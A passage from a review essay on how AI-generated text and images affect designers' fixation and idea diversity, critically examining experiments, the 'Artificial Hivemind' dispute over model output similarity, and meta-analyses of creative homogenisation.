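None of these ratings measures fixation. Each person submitted only one design per task, and nobody compared the designs with the AI's output. Chen, Song and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked fixation by focusing on how AI triggers ideas. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues, even though images look better in one study and text in the other.

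### Does an abstract picture behave like a sentence?

Text usually leaves more unspecified than an image does, so comparing the two tends to confound modality with abstraction. If text causes less fixation because it is vaguer, making images more abstract should also reduce fixation, but it shouldn't make much difference if the benefit comes from the words themselves.

*The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type* (Ge and Hou, 2025) compared abstract and realistic pictures in an experiment with 84 environmental design students. The students had to plan an exhibition that would give the impression of a vast terracotta army using only a single warrior and horse. As references, half received two photographs from the Terracotta Warriors museum, and half received two abstract paintings of geometric blocks based on those photographs.

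They then had 30 minutes to come up with ideas using an image generator. Half of each group used ChatGPT-4o to turn written descriptions into images, and half used Midjourney to turn existing images into new ones. Eight experts scored the ideas from 1 to 7. The scores for the number and range of ideas are rankings of students against one another, not counts.

| Average score | Photographs | Abstract paintings | Midjourney, from images | ChatGPT-4o, from text |
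|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 2.89 | 3.60 | 2.81 | 3.69 |
| Number of ideas | 3.05 | 3.61 | 2.74 | 3.92 |
| Range of ideas | 2.94 | 3.62 | 2.70 | 3.85 |
| Repetition of the AI's images | 3.10 | 3.72 | 3.00 | 3.84 |

Students with abstract paintings had more original and more varied ideas, as you would expect if an abstract picture worked like text, but their sketches also repeated more features of the images they had made with AI. Similarly, students who prompted the AI in words had more original and more varied ideas than those who started from images, but they also copied more.

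This study is one of the few to measure both copying from the AI and the range of people's ideas, and the two rose together. That supports the suspicion that the sentence group in Liu and colleagues' experiment may have escaped their first idea partly by adopting the AI's. In both studies, people could have become more original by following the AI to ideas they wouldn't have reached alone.

Ge and Hou base their advice on their results, and it depends on the designer's goal. For creative ideas early in a project, they prefer written prompts and abstract references. To avoid repeating the AI's images, they suggest starting from images and using realistic references. A designer can't follow both, so it matters whether copying the AI is a problem for the task.

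However, the experiment doesn't quite settle the question about sentences, because the abstract paintings were what students started with, not what the AI gave them. A student looking at geometric blocks may have typed something unusual and received a realistic image. The number of ideas also rose along with their range, so the range may have widened partly because there were more ideas. The comparison between prompting with words and prompting with images used two different products, either of which might be better for other reasons.

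The study also had no group without AI and no group assigned to receive AI text, so it can show that one kind of picture works better than another, but not that the better kind works as well as text.

### When vague text narrows and vague pictures widen

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Modality and fidelity*, varied both text and pictures, though with prepared slides instead of an AI tool. They asked 72 design students to invent products that help people exercise. The students saw one of three kinds of text and one of three kinds of picture:

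| | None | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No text | A working principle or technology | A description of a product |
| Picture | No picture | A place where people might use a product | A product |

Combining these gave nine groups of eight, including one that saw nothing. The specific text for a cordless skipping rope, for example, described the product's function and appearance, while the vague picture showed only where someone might use it.

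In the first phase of quick idea generation, experts rated ideas from students who had seen pictures of places as more novel and more varied than ideas from students who had seen pictures of products or no pictures. One student who looked at a playground thought of both smart insoles and equipment for stretching before a run. Students who had seen pictures of products said they felt constrained by them.

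Vague text had nearly the opposite effect. Students who read about working principles had less varied ideas than those who had no text, and their ideas in the next phase were also less novel. They struggled to turn a principle into a product when nothing else on the slide helped them. Similarly, in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, general strategies narrowed people's range of ideas more than finished ideas did.

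Students who read product descriptions were the most likely to paraphrase, modify or add to what they had seen. Specific text can therefore give people features to repeat, just as a picture can, even if those features are functions instead of shapes.

Seeing a situation that raised several problems to solve seems to have helped people, and a picture of a swimming pool presented such a situation better than a sentence about a sensor did. These results make it hard to believe that text generally frees people's thinking and pictures generally restrict it. They also count against the simpler idea that anything vague widens people's thinking.

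The example also shows why "abstract" is a confusing word for suggestions. A photograph of a swimming pool can be sharp and detailed without suggesting any particular product. Chen, Li and colleagues call such a picture low in fidelity because it doesn't show a solution, though its fidelity may be high in the sense of how finished it looks. A blurred rendering of a skipping rope would look unfinished but show most of the solution.

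The experiment doesn't cleanly test whether text and pictures differ in effect, even though it crossed the two. Its statistical tests compared texts only with other texts and pictures only with other pictures. The vague versions also differed in content. The text described a sensor and the picture showed a pool, which would probably inspire different ideas even if both were described in words. Four of the groups saw only a text or only a picture, but each had just eight people, too few for a reliable direct comparison.

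### The missing experiment

A better experiment would give people the same AI idea in different forms. A language model could first write a set of ideas, and the researchers could then turn each one into a vague text, a detailed text, a vague picture and a detailed picture. For a child's chair, these might be:

| | Vague | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "a chair that greets you like an animal" | "a yellow plastic chair with four short legs and a bear's face" |
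| Picture | a loose sketch in which two arcs could be ears or handles | a finished rendering of the yellow bear chair |

Each participant would see only one of these forms, and a fifth group would get no suggestions. If pictures themselves cause fixation, both picture groups should stay closer to the suggestion than the text groups. If detail is the cause, the detailed-text group should stay about as close as the rendering group. If both matter, the rendering group should stay closest.

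The vague picture would be the hardest to make. Blurring a rendering, somewhat as *Inkspire* does, hides its details but may leave the bear recognizable. The researchers would have to ask other people beforehand what they saw in each suggestion, to check that the vague text and the vague picture could be interpreted in about as many ways.

The suggestions should also be prepared before anyone starts, so that they don't depend on what participants type. This would make the experiment less like ordinary AI use, but it would make the cause much clearer.

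Everyone would then need to produce many ideas, so that human judges could count how many different kinds each person had. The judges should separately check whether those ideas share the underlying idea of the AI's suggestion, and whether they share its visible parts.

Such a study would have to be larger than any of those above. It would need about 32 people in each of the four AI groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference of half a standard deviation between text and pictures. It would need about 126 in each to have the same chance of detecting that detail matters more in pictures than in text, if the effect of detail differed by half a standard deviation between the two. The largest groups in the existing experiments had around 40.

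## Does making a vague idea concrete early help it or close it off?

Design researchers often recommend keeping early representations rough, which implies that a detailed image should do the most harm while an idea is still vague. An experiment comparing AI text with AI images for ideas at different stages suggests nearly the reverse. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) summarize the argument for this advice in *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*. A rough prototype keeps attention on the overall concept, they write, while a polished one can commit people to a direction before they have considered others. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) applies this argument to chatbots, which often return a finished result before the user has explored anything.

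### Ideas for a crowded train

In *Agency Configurations in Generative AI Ideation*, Gordetzki, Blohm and colleagues (2026) asked 276 people in the United States how to improve a journey on a crowded train. Participants first wrote down their own idea. One group then read a GPT-3.5 description, at most 50 words long, of someone using that idea. A second group saw a DALL-E 3 picture of such a scene. The researchers call these AI outputs concretisations because they turn a rough idea into something specific. A third group had no AI and was told to imagine how other people might use the idea. Participants then revised their written idea and could repeat the process as often as they liked, making 428 revisions in total.

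The researchers scored each revision automatically. For novelty, they used embeddings to measure how far it was from the three most similar ideas. For usefulness, GPT-4o rated how feasible the idea was, how clearly the participant had described it, and how well it served different kinds of passenger. The creativity score was the average of the two. The researchers measured effort by combining the number of keystrokes with the time between the first and last keystroke.

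They also scored each idea's maturity, meaning how specific and actionable its description was. Among ideas for making an overnight train more comfortable, for example, "adding something soft" is less mature than "adding a bed".

The text group's revisions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher for creativity than the image group's. Gordetzki and colleagues describe this as an 18% improvement, but that figure compares percentile ranks, not creativity scores. The average idea ranked at the 60th percentile in the text group and at the 51st in the image group, and the nine-point gap is 18% of 51. The text group also did better than people without AI, while the image group did not differ reliably from them.

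The automatic scores are questionable. When 88 people rated 158 of the ideas, their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at only 0.27, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation in human ratings. In the drawing experiment by Liu and colleagues, where text also did better than images, GPT-4's scores matched human ratings much more closely.

The researchers attribute the image group's lower scores partly to fixation, but they did not compare participants' revisions with the AI's output. One participant in the text group had proposed robots that drive trains and greet passengers. GPT-3.5 wrote about "friendly robotic train conductors" with "human-like interactions" aboard "futuristic trains", and the participant's next version used all three phrases. A participant in the image group had proposed a vending machine for hot dinners, saw a picture of it, and switched to fruit and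 vegetables. Two cases are too few to tell which group copied more, but the first shows that someone given a text concretisation can largely repeat it.

Borrowed phrases could have raised the text group's scores, as they could have in Liu and colleagues' experiment. But if many people borrowed similar phrases, their ideas would also have looked less novel.

### Who decides what the idea contains?

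Gordetzki and colleagues explain the result by "agency configurations", their term for how a person and an AI system divide the work of deciding what an idea contains. To draw the vending machine, an image generator has to set its size, its place in the carriage and who is using it. The participant can then do little more than inspect the image and accept or reject it, which the researchers regard as close to automation. A short text might mention only a commuter who buys an apple on the way to work. The participant has to imagine the rest and so makes more of the decisions, which the researchers call augmentation.

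This is plausible, but nobody measured who decided what. The closest evidence is that image users put about 24% less effort into each revision than people without AI, while text users put in about as much as people without AI. So the images reduced the ordinary effort of thinking about an idea, and the text didn't add to it.

But people with pictures seem to have made smaller changes more often, so their total effort may have been about the same as that of people without AI. The image group made 166 revisions, the text group 139 and the group without AI 123. If the groups were about equal in size, that is 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 revisions per person. The measure of effort also starts with the first keystroke, so it misses any time people spent studying a picture before they typed.

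A language model can also take over decisions. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people whose ideas for car parts GPT-4.1 rewrote rated their mental effort at 41 out of 100, compared with 57 for people without AI and 60 for people who got questions from the model instead. They also felt less ownership of the idea. Yet automotive experts gave the rewritten ideas the highest average rating for quality, 3.11 compared with 2.68 for ideas developed without AI. Both kinds of help were text, so the share of decisions a person makes can change without a change in modality, and the person's idea can get better ratings even when the model makes most of the decisions.

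The 50-word limit in the train experiment matters for the same reason. A two-page chatbot answer about the vending machine would leave the user much less to decide, so the result may not extend to the long answers chatbots often give.

Gordetzki, Blohm and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation in *Refining Ideas with Generative AI*, a conference abstract from the same project. They suggested that text works better because it leads people to picture what would happen if their idea were carried out. The later article treats this mental picturing as a background factor. After the researchers adjusted for it and for other factors, such as age and how creative participants considered themselves, text's lead over images fell from 0.29 to 0.23 standard deviations. Both explanations are compatible with the result.

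### Do images help vague ideas and constrain mature ones?

According to the article, the details in an image can stimulate someone whose idea is very immature, but become constraining as the idea matures. A language model can do little with a vague idea, but its text gives people more to build on as the idea becomes more specific.

The published regression makes it possible to work out what this means in numbers. The table gives approximate differences in creativity, in standard deviations.

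| Maturity of the idea | Text compared with images | Images compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Text has no advantage over images for vague ideas but a considerable one for mature ideas. However, the last column doesn't show that images held mature ideas back. Its estimates don't get worse as ideas mature, and they are uncertain enough that images may have made no difference at any stage. The article's claim that images constrain mature ideas is true only in comparison with text. People with mature ideas gained more from a short description than from a picture, and may have done just as well with the picture as with no AI.

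The researchers also didn't assign how mature each participant's idea was. People who wrote specific ideas may have been better writers or more interested in the task, and so more able to use a written scenario. To test whether maturity itself makes the difference, researchers would have to randomly give participants vague or specific ideas.

The evidence that images are better for very vague ideas is weaker still. It comes from an additional analysis of ideas more than one standard deviation below average maturity. Their creativity scores averaged 0.30 in the image group and 0.23 in the text group, a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations. Gordetzki and colleagues call this difference significant, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.12, but that interval is far too narrow. Even a comparison of all 305 revisions from the two groups would have a margin of error more than four times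 as large. The calculation may be wrong, or the interval may use a different scale. These vague ideas also scored above average in both groups, which is odd because maturity and creativity otherwise rose together.

The safer conclusion is that a picture and a short text work about equally well for a vague idea. Even this contradicts the usual warning, which implies that a picture should do worst when the idea is vague.

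*Computational Creativity in the AI Era*, the editorial for the journal issue in which the experiment appears, draws on the experiment to recommend matching fidelity to the maturity of the idea, with vivid images for immature ideas and text for more developed ones. But the experiment didn't vary the fidelity of the images, which all had DALL-E's default vivid style. A rough sketch might have helped people with vague ideas just as much.

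Few people may choose to create a picture of their idea on their own. In a follow-up, 53 people used ChatGPT however they liked for the same task, and fewer than one in ten used it to visualize their idea. The follow-up group's ideas scored lower than those of the text and image groups, but this was a separate study, so differences between the participants may partly explain the lower scores.

### One idea at three stages

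Early detail could both help an idea and close off others. Suppose, for example, that someone wants to make it easier to find a seat on a crowded train.

At first, the person has only that wish. An image generator can't draw it without choosing a way to achieve it, so it might show a passenger looking at a map of free seats on a phone. The person can then improve this definite proposal, perhaps by letting passengers filter for seats near the toilets, and a judge would probably rate the result above the original wish. But the person may never think of folding seats, cheaper tickets for quieter trains or lights on the platform, because they saw the phone before looking for alternatives. A sentence about a passenger who is relieved to sit down would have left all of these open, but it would have given the person very little to work with.

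Now suppose the person has settled on lights above the carriage doors that show how full each carriage is. An image generator has fewer details to fill in, but its picture can still be informative. It might show the lights above a crowd that has already gathered at the doors, and the person would realize that the information comes too late. A written scene could show the same problem by describing a passenger who sees a red light and has to run along the platform. How much the picture or the scene helps depends mainly on whether it happens to expose a weakness in the idea.

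Later, the idea has become a strip along the platform edge that turns green, yellow or red two minutes before the train arrives, based on weight sensors in the carriages. A picture will mostly show what the person already imagines, and they may respond by changing the shade of green. A short written scene about a colour-blind passenger might lead them to add symbols. The picture is less useful than it was earlier, but it also does less harm to the search for alternatives, because the person has already chosen a direction.

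An image can therefore improve a vague idea and also make the person less likely to think of a different one. Gordetzki and colleagues scored the quality of each revised idea but didn't measure the alternatives people never considered, which are the main concern of those who warn against early detail. Their participants also wrote down an idea before seeing any AI output, so the experiment can't show what happens when people see a finished picture before they have thought of anything.

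### When the first design is already polished

Studies of longer tasks give some idea of what happens to the alternatives. Chen, Du and colleagues had 24 designers and product managers from one software company work on an app with two AI tools, for 20 minutes each. Google's Stitch turned a typed request into polished screens. MindSpan, a research prototype, prompted participants for details about the app's users and their goals, offered a range of options in words, and only then drew rough screens.

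Participants using Stitch mostly adjusted details, such as fonts and colours, and none started over with a new prompt to pursue a different design. One said that seeing a design straight away "framed my mindset into focusing on visual refinement". When asked whether they could explore a wide range of directions, participants gave Stitch a median rating of 2 out of 7 and MindSpan 4.5.

This fits the warning about early polish, but the tools also differed in how they took requests and how many options they offered. MindSpan might have encouraged just as much exploration with polished screens. Participants may also have stayed with their first design without being attached to it. Some asked Stitch for larger changes, such as a map view, and it either didn't make them or returned something irrelevant. With only 20 minutes, others may have had no reason to start again.

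Participants' ratings of the screens don't support the warning. They gave both tools a median of 5 out of 7 for letting them focus on the overall concept, which rough screens are supposed to do better. They also thought the polished screens suited their stage of work better (5 against 3), even though the task was to explore a new product. Their reasons had a lot to do with showing the design to colleagues and handing it on, so they were judging how useful the screens were at work, not the range of ideas.

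*Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, by Bhat, Shah and colleagues, describes similar behaviour in 14 people who redesigned Apple's or Google's health app in the summer of 2026. They first collected ideas on sticky notes, then used Figma Make to turn them into clickable screens. They often changed elements, added features or corrected mistakes, but rarely discarded the structure for a different one.

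The tool clearly helped with ideas that people couldn't yet express well. One participant called their own prompt "not very coherent" but found that the screen captured what they meant. Another rejected a progress bar for tracking the menstrual cycle, and Figma Make proposed four other directions. The participant chose a display of the cycle's phases and said they wouldn't have thought of it. Rejecting the first concrete version led this participant to a better idea.

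In other cases the tool made decisions that people didn't want. One participant asked for activity goals that adapt to events such as illness. Figma Make added a multiplier for adjusting them, but the participant would have preferred it to ask how the goal should change. Another wanted to turn the navigation bar into a text field for a chatbot, but got an ordinary chat window with a new label in the bar. The three people who designed chatbots ended up with much the same layout.

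Even so, participants reported feeling in control of the design (4.3 out of 5 on average) and mostly didn't feel that the AI had pushed them in a particular direction (2.5). Bhat and colleagues found that people didn't mind an unrequested feature if they liked it. A feeling of control is therefore poor evidence of who decided what the design contains, since people who like the tool's choices may feel in control without having made them.

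The study also does not show that the first screen caused people to stop exploring. Each new version took between two and ten minutes in a session of about an hour, so starting over was slow. One participant had discussed five features but asked for only one, and another narrowed a broad idea because a second prompt would have taken too long. Everyone also started from a familiar app, which could have limited their ideas before the AI produced anything. No comparison group worked on paper or with a faster tool. Bhat and colleagues describe a pattern they saw among 14 people, but they did not count how often anyone started over.

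### What groups stop talking about

*Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (Kubota, Maruya and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of an idea people develop once they have a picture of it. In September 2025, 31 visitors to a Japanese science museum, from schoolchildren to people over 60, worked in eight groups to imagine future cities with digital signs. They wrote down their own thoughts for about five minutes, then saw an AI image the researchers had prepared. They then discussed their ideas while a facilitator turned the discussion into a prompt, usually for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and showed them the result. Each group went through two to four rounds.

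As the rounds went on, the groups worked out in detail what the city looked like and where things stood, but spent less time on what the signs were for, who would use them and what would power them. In one group, several people had suggested using signs in a disaster, for example to give news of missing people in parks. The facilitator included this in the prompt, but the picture mainly showed roads with built-in signs, another participant's idea. The group then talked about traffic lanes, although nobody had decided to drop the disaster signs. Someone asked where the park had gone, but the recording picked up nothing more from them.

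A creativity score would miss this kind of loss, because the road signs may have been a good idea. This loss is what one would expect if people respond to what a picture shows clearly, such as shape and position, and neglect what it can only suggest, such as purpose. The image generator also influenced whose idea the group developed by making one person's proposal prominent.

But in another group, a picture made people reconsider the purpose. They had suggested putting displays on bridges, roads and guardrails. Each suggestion had sounded reasonable in words, but when an image showed all of them together, the participants found the city too artificial and said they wouldn't want to go there. One of them changed their mind about signs altogether and proposed showing information only to people who wanted it. In a third group, the image happened to include semi-transparent screens, which gave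 someone the idea of displaying information without spoiling the view.

These cases refute the claim that a detailed picture always closes off a vague idea. They also show how a picture can do so, since the recordings and prompts trace the disaster signs from the discussion to the prompt and then to the picture that left them out. They don't show how common either outcome is, or whether the groups would have kept talking about disasters without the pictures. Conversations about a design often move from its purpose to its details anyway, and no groups used only words or hand-drawn sketches.

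The researchers also took part in what they studied, writing the prompts and choosing which pictures to show. The first author, who led the analysis, had already formed the impression during the workshops that images were drawing attention to visible features. Kubota and colleagues disclose this and say they looked for cases that didn't fit, which makes the account more credible but can't replace a comparison.

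In *Generative AI and Extended Reality in Collaborative Architectural Design Education* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), four teams of architectural engineering students used AI images and 3D models to design a community space, while three teams worked as usual. The students with AI said it helped them visualize their ideas but was hard to control, and a panel rated both groups' presentations about the same. But the students with AI also explored their designs in virtual-reality headsets, so the study can't separate the effects of the two technologies, and with seven teams it could have missed a large effect.

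## How varied are the suggestions that the models themselves give?

Fixation makes people's ideas more alike when they all see nearly the same AI suggestion, but the group can still produce a wide range of ideas if each person sees a different one. Language models usually give less varied answers than people do, but the most common way of measuring this exaggerates the difference.

### Models and people on the same tests

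In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 language models and 102 people three creativity tests. The first asked for creative uses of everyday objects such as a fork. The second gave a starting word and asked for a chain of up to 20 associations. The third asked for ten words as unrelated to one another as possible.

For the main comparison, the researchers kept seven models from seven different developers. They combined each respondent's answers to a prompt into one text, embedded it, and measured the distances between respondents:

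| Average distance between respondents | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chains of associations | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even though each model on its own scored about as well as a person for originality. Some of the people may have secretly used AI, but data that other researchers collected in person, before chatbots were common, showed a similar range of answers.

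Part of the gap came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the gap halved, to 0.71 against 0.85. Choosing models from different developers added little variety, since five models from Meta's Llama family were hardly more alike than the seven unrelated ones.

Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising them $200 for the best score, raised the distance for object uses from 0.46 to 0.58. But telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it slightly, to 0.49, so asking for creativity may not explain the whole increase.

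### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

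In the best-known example, models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. Their 1,250 answers formed two main groups on a two-dimensional plot, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues warn that using several models may not bring real diversity, and that repeatedly seeing such similar answers could make people think more alike.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) argues that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues first object to the comparison with random pairs. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. They therefore compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of these pairs exceeded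 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting intended to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same request.

They also dispute that the metaphors fall into two groups. They had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of 2,150 answers from the original project, and weaving in only 3%. Among 750 answers from 15 other models, mostly newer ones, the shares were 81% and 14%. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones.

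Even with this correction, most answers about time still include a river, which is a problem for someone who wants a fresh metaphor. Time was an unusually repetitive topic, though. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

Another disputed figure measures how easily the models can be told apart. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to the first case, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 varied sources.

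The original study also had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might do so as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Critics of the *Artificial Hivemind* paper also reject its argument that developers need to change how they train models. Rewording the request made the answers more varied as measured by embeddings, and the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not reliably increase, and more answers could not be classified. One version of the paper makes weaker claims than the ones they criticize. It describes the random pairs as only a reference for the similarity scale, and training as only one part of the solution.

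The evidence that models are more alike than people are is stronger than the evidence that models have collapsed into a hivemind. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people, but they too relied on embeddings.

### Why models repeat themselves

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) also found that embedding similarity can reflect similar wording rather than similar ideas. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, while two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored 0.37.

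The researchers therefore sorted ideas into categories. They asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness products each, and classified every product by its area of fitness, the psychological need it served and its form. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, and GPT-4o's covered 89. The standardized gap between people and GPT-4o would have been two to three times as large if measured with embeddings instead of categories.

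Deng and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is a lack of what they call knowledge partitioning. Each person knows a different small part of the world, so a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows migrating birds. But a language model learns from millions of people's writing, and every new session draws on the same mixture. Training on combined human ratings may narrow that mixture further.

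To test this, they looked only at first ideas. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and only 4.2 for ten sessions of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The minimum is three, when all ten ideas belong to the same categories, so nearly all the GPT-5.6 Sol sessions began with ideas in the same categories.

The second mechanism is fixation. A model generates each new idea from the conversation so far, so if the first product tracks progress, later ones are more likely to do so too. Within a session, GPT-4o added about 1.02 new categories per idea, the same as people. Each idea could add up to three, but a lower rate doesn't prove fixation, because sensible fitness products may belong to only a few categories. The matching rates suggest that GPT-4o's sessions were less varied as a group mainly because they started from similar ideas.

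Different prompts addressed the two problems. Giving each session the persona of a randomly chosen ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised the number of combinations from 89 to 208, the same number that people produced. Personas of fitness entrepreneurs raised it only to 164. But the ordinary personas also made each session narrower, at 0.88 new categories per idea.

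To reduce fixation, Deng and colleagues had the model list short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different, and then write out the ideas. With 83 sessions per group, this raised the number of combinations from 85 to 152. Adding ordinary personas raised it to 240, more than the 196 from 83 people. A similar procedure didn't help people, who covered 184 combinations when they used it.

Prompting can therefore more than make up for the missing range, at least for fitness products. But people who type a simple request won't get this benefit unless the tool adds personas and revisions for them. Real users do vary their requests, though, whereas the 99 default sessions all used the same one. In the chatbot-avatar experiment, participants typed "goddess" and "dragon" as well as "robot".

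Other attempts to increase variety have had mixed results. According to *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts designed to overcome fixation can make individual ideas more novel, but different models still mostly propose digital technology. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that increasing the randomness of a model's output mainly changes the wording. It also finds that different models tend to give different answers, so switching models may help somewhat.

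The material that users supply also affects how varied a model's suggestions are. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, generated 45,000 research ideas with ten models. When a model received the same eight papers each time, its ideas were 6 to 18% less diverse than when it received none. But for four of the five methods of choosing papers, the pooled ideas from different sets of papers were 10 to 18% more diverse than ideas generated without papers. A team that gives a model the same references every time may therefore narrow the model's suggestions, much as an example can narrow a person's ideas.

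### Do reasoning models explore more widely?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, gave more varied suggestions than other models in a study by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. The researchers took unsolved puzzles from scientists' own papers and asked 26 models to propose hypotheses. The seven reasoning models proposed a wider range of hypotheses, while those from the 19 models without reasoning were very similar to each other. The diversity of the reasoning models' hypotheses did not differ significantly from that of the scientists' own, and model size alone did not explain why reasoning models gave more varied hypotheses.

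This seems to contradict the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a reasoning model but had less varied first ideas than GPT-4o. The studies measured different things, though. Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses from several reasoning models working on detailed puzzles, while Deng and colleagues compared repeated sessions of one model given a one-line request. Several models can differ from one another even if each repeats itself, and a detailed puzzle may give them more information to build on. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), however, warns that asking several models for hypotheses may not produce the desired variation.

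Suggestions that vary widely can still leave out a kind of idea. Scientists occasionally predict that something will have no effect, but every model made such predictions much less often. In 91% of the cases where the scientists predicted no effect, none of the models did.

### Repetition in generated images

Researchers have published less about repetition in images. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) shows three pictures that GPT-Image-2 made of "marriage" and three of "freedom". Wedding rings and hearts recurred in the marriage pictures, and open arms or released birds in the freedom pictures, while other models depicted the concepts differently. Six pictures can only illustrate the repetition, but they contain the sort of stock symbols that Liu and colleagues tried to get people to avoid in their drawing experiment.

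*Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined both text and images. Ten novice designers used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Midjourney to create 96 office chair designs, each with a description and a picture. The researchers compared these with 105 chairs from the Red Dot design competition.

ChatGPT often returned to the same themes. One participant wanted a soft, cosy chair inspired by a cloud and kept getting suggestions of sleek, high-tech offices, apparently because "cloud" also suggests cloud computing. Another got words like "modular" and "sensors" even for chairs based on yoga balls.

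The numbers for text are less convincing. Chen and colleagues scored each collection by the share of its keywords that didn't appear in the other, which was about 68% for ChatGPT and 78% for Red Dot. The number of shared keywords is the same for both, so the score depends only on how many different keywords each collection has, and the Red Dot descriptions contained more keywords overall (1,104 against 712). ChatGPT's vocabulary was about as varied relative to these totals, with 37 different keywords per 100 compared with 36 for Red Dot.

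The researchers used the image model CLIP to measure the average distance between pictures. Midjourney's chairs were 15% closer together than the Red Dot chairs in shape and 17% closer in colour, but only 2% closer in texture and 1% closer overall. Many were also shown from the same viewpoint, and only two of the 96 were shown from the front.

Some of this sameness may come from the participants. Ten people made all the AI chairs in short sessions, while the Red Dot entries had passed through a design competition. Nearly all the participants also pasted ChatGPT's text straight into Midjourney, so repetition in the text could carry over into the pictures.

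Asking a model to describe a generated picture, then generating a new picture from that description, creates a loop. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) gives the example of "a happy day". The image generator has to add details, the next description includes them, and the next picture adds more. In that study, loops that start from a picture stay more constrained, although *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that they tend to drift from the original.

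Such loops can settle quickly. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), the similarity between successive pictures was generally above 0.75 from the second round. To find out whether the loops settled on stock motifs, researchers would also have to check whether loops with very different starting points end up with similar pictures.

None of these studies measures the diversity of text and image models on the same scale. Chen and colleagues counted keywords for text and measured CLIP distances for pictures, and the loop experiment used different embeddings for text and pictures. A similarity of 0.8 between two texts therefore can't be compared with a similarity of 0.75 between two pictures.

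Counting ideas would be a fairer way to compare how varied generated text and images are. Researchers could ask a language model and an image generator to express "freedom" 50 times each, have people identify the main idea in every result, and compare how often each model's most common idea appears.

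## Does narrowing in individuals make creative work more alike across people?

People who create with AI tend to produce slightly more similar work, but not necessarily because each of them explored less. Fixation and homogenisation can each occur without the other, as the example of three people drawing avatars showed.

### How large is the effect?

De Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who worked with generative AI. On average, AI made their work more alike by 0.334 standard deviations, according to *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the conference version of the meta-analysis. If similarity follows a bell curve, there is about a 59% chance that a random work made with AI is closer to the rest of its group than a random work made without AI is to its own, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

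An effect of this size would be hard to notice in a few works. The effect size also doesn't measure how many different ideas a group loses, because it only compares the increase in similarity with the ordinary variation between works.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, compares four kinds of task. The effect was strongest for idea generation, such as finding ways to improve public transport. Divergent thinking (such as listing uses for a paperclip), writing and visual art didn't differ clearly from one another. Dolan suggests that people rely more on the AI when a problem calls for specific solutions. Such problems may also have fewer sensible answers, making two people more likely to get the same suggestion. There were only about five studies per kind of task on average, so the lack of a clear difference doesn't show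 that AI affects visual art as much as writing.

The meta-analysis also covers real-world data, such as essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and again finds a small loss of diversity. In a few studies, people who had used AI then did a new task without it, and their work still seemed more alike. Both findings are tentative because each rests on a small group of studies.

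The researchers told Dolan that AI can lead people to "think alike", but work made with AI can't show this, because some of its ideas and wording may come from the model. Work that people do after they stop using AI is better evidence. In the five-day ChatGPT experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, students' ideas remained more alike after they lost access, although there was no sign that any one student's range had narrowed. This lasting effect would matter a great deal if it is real.

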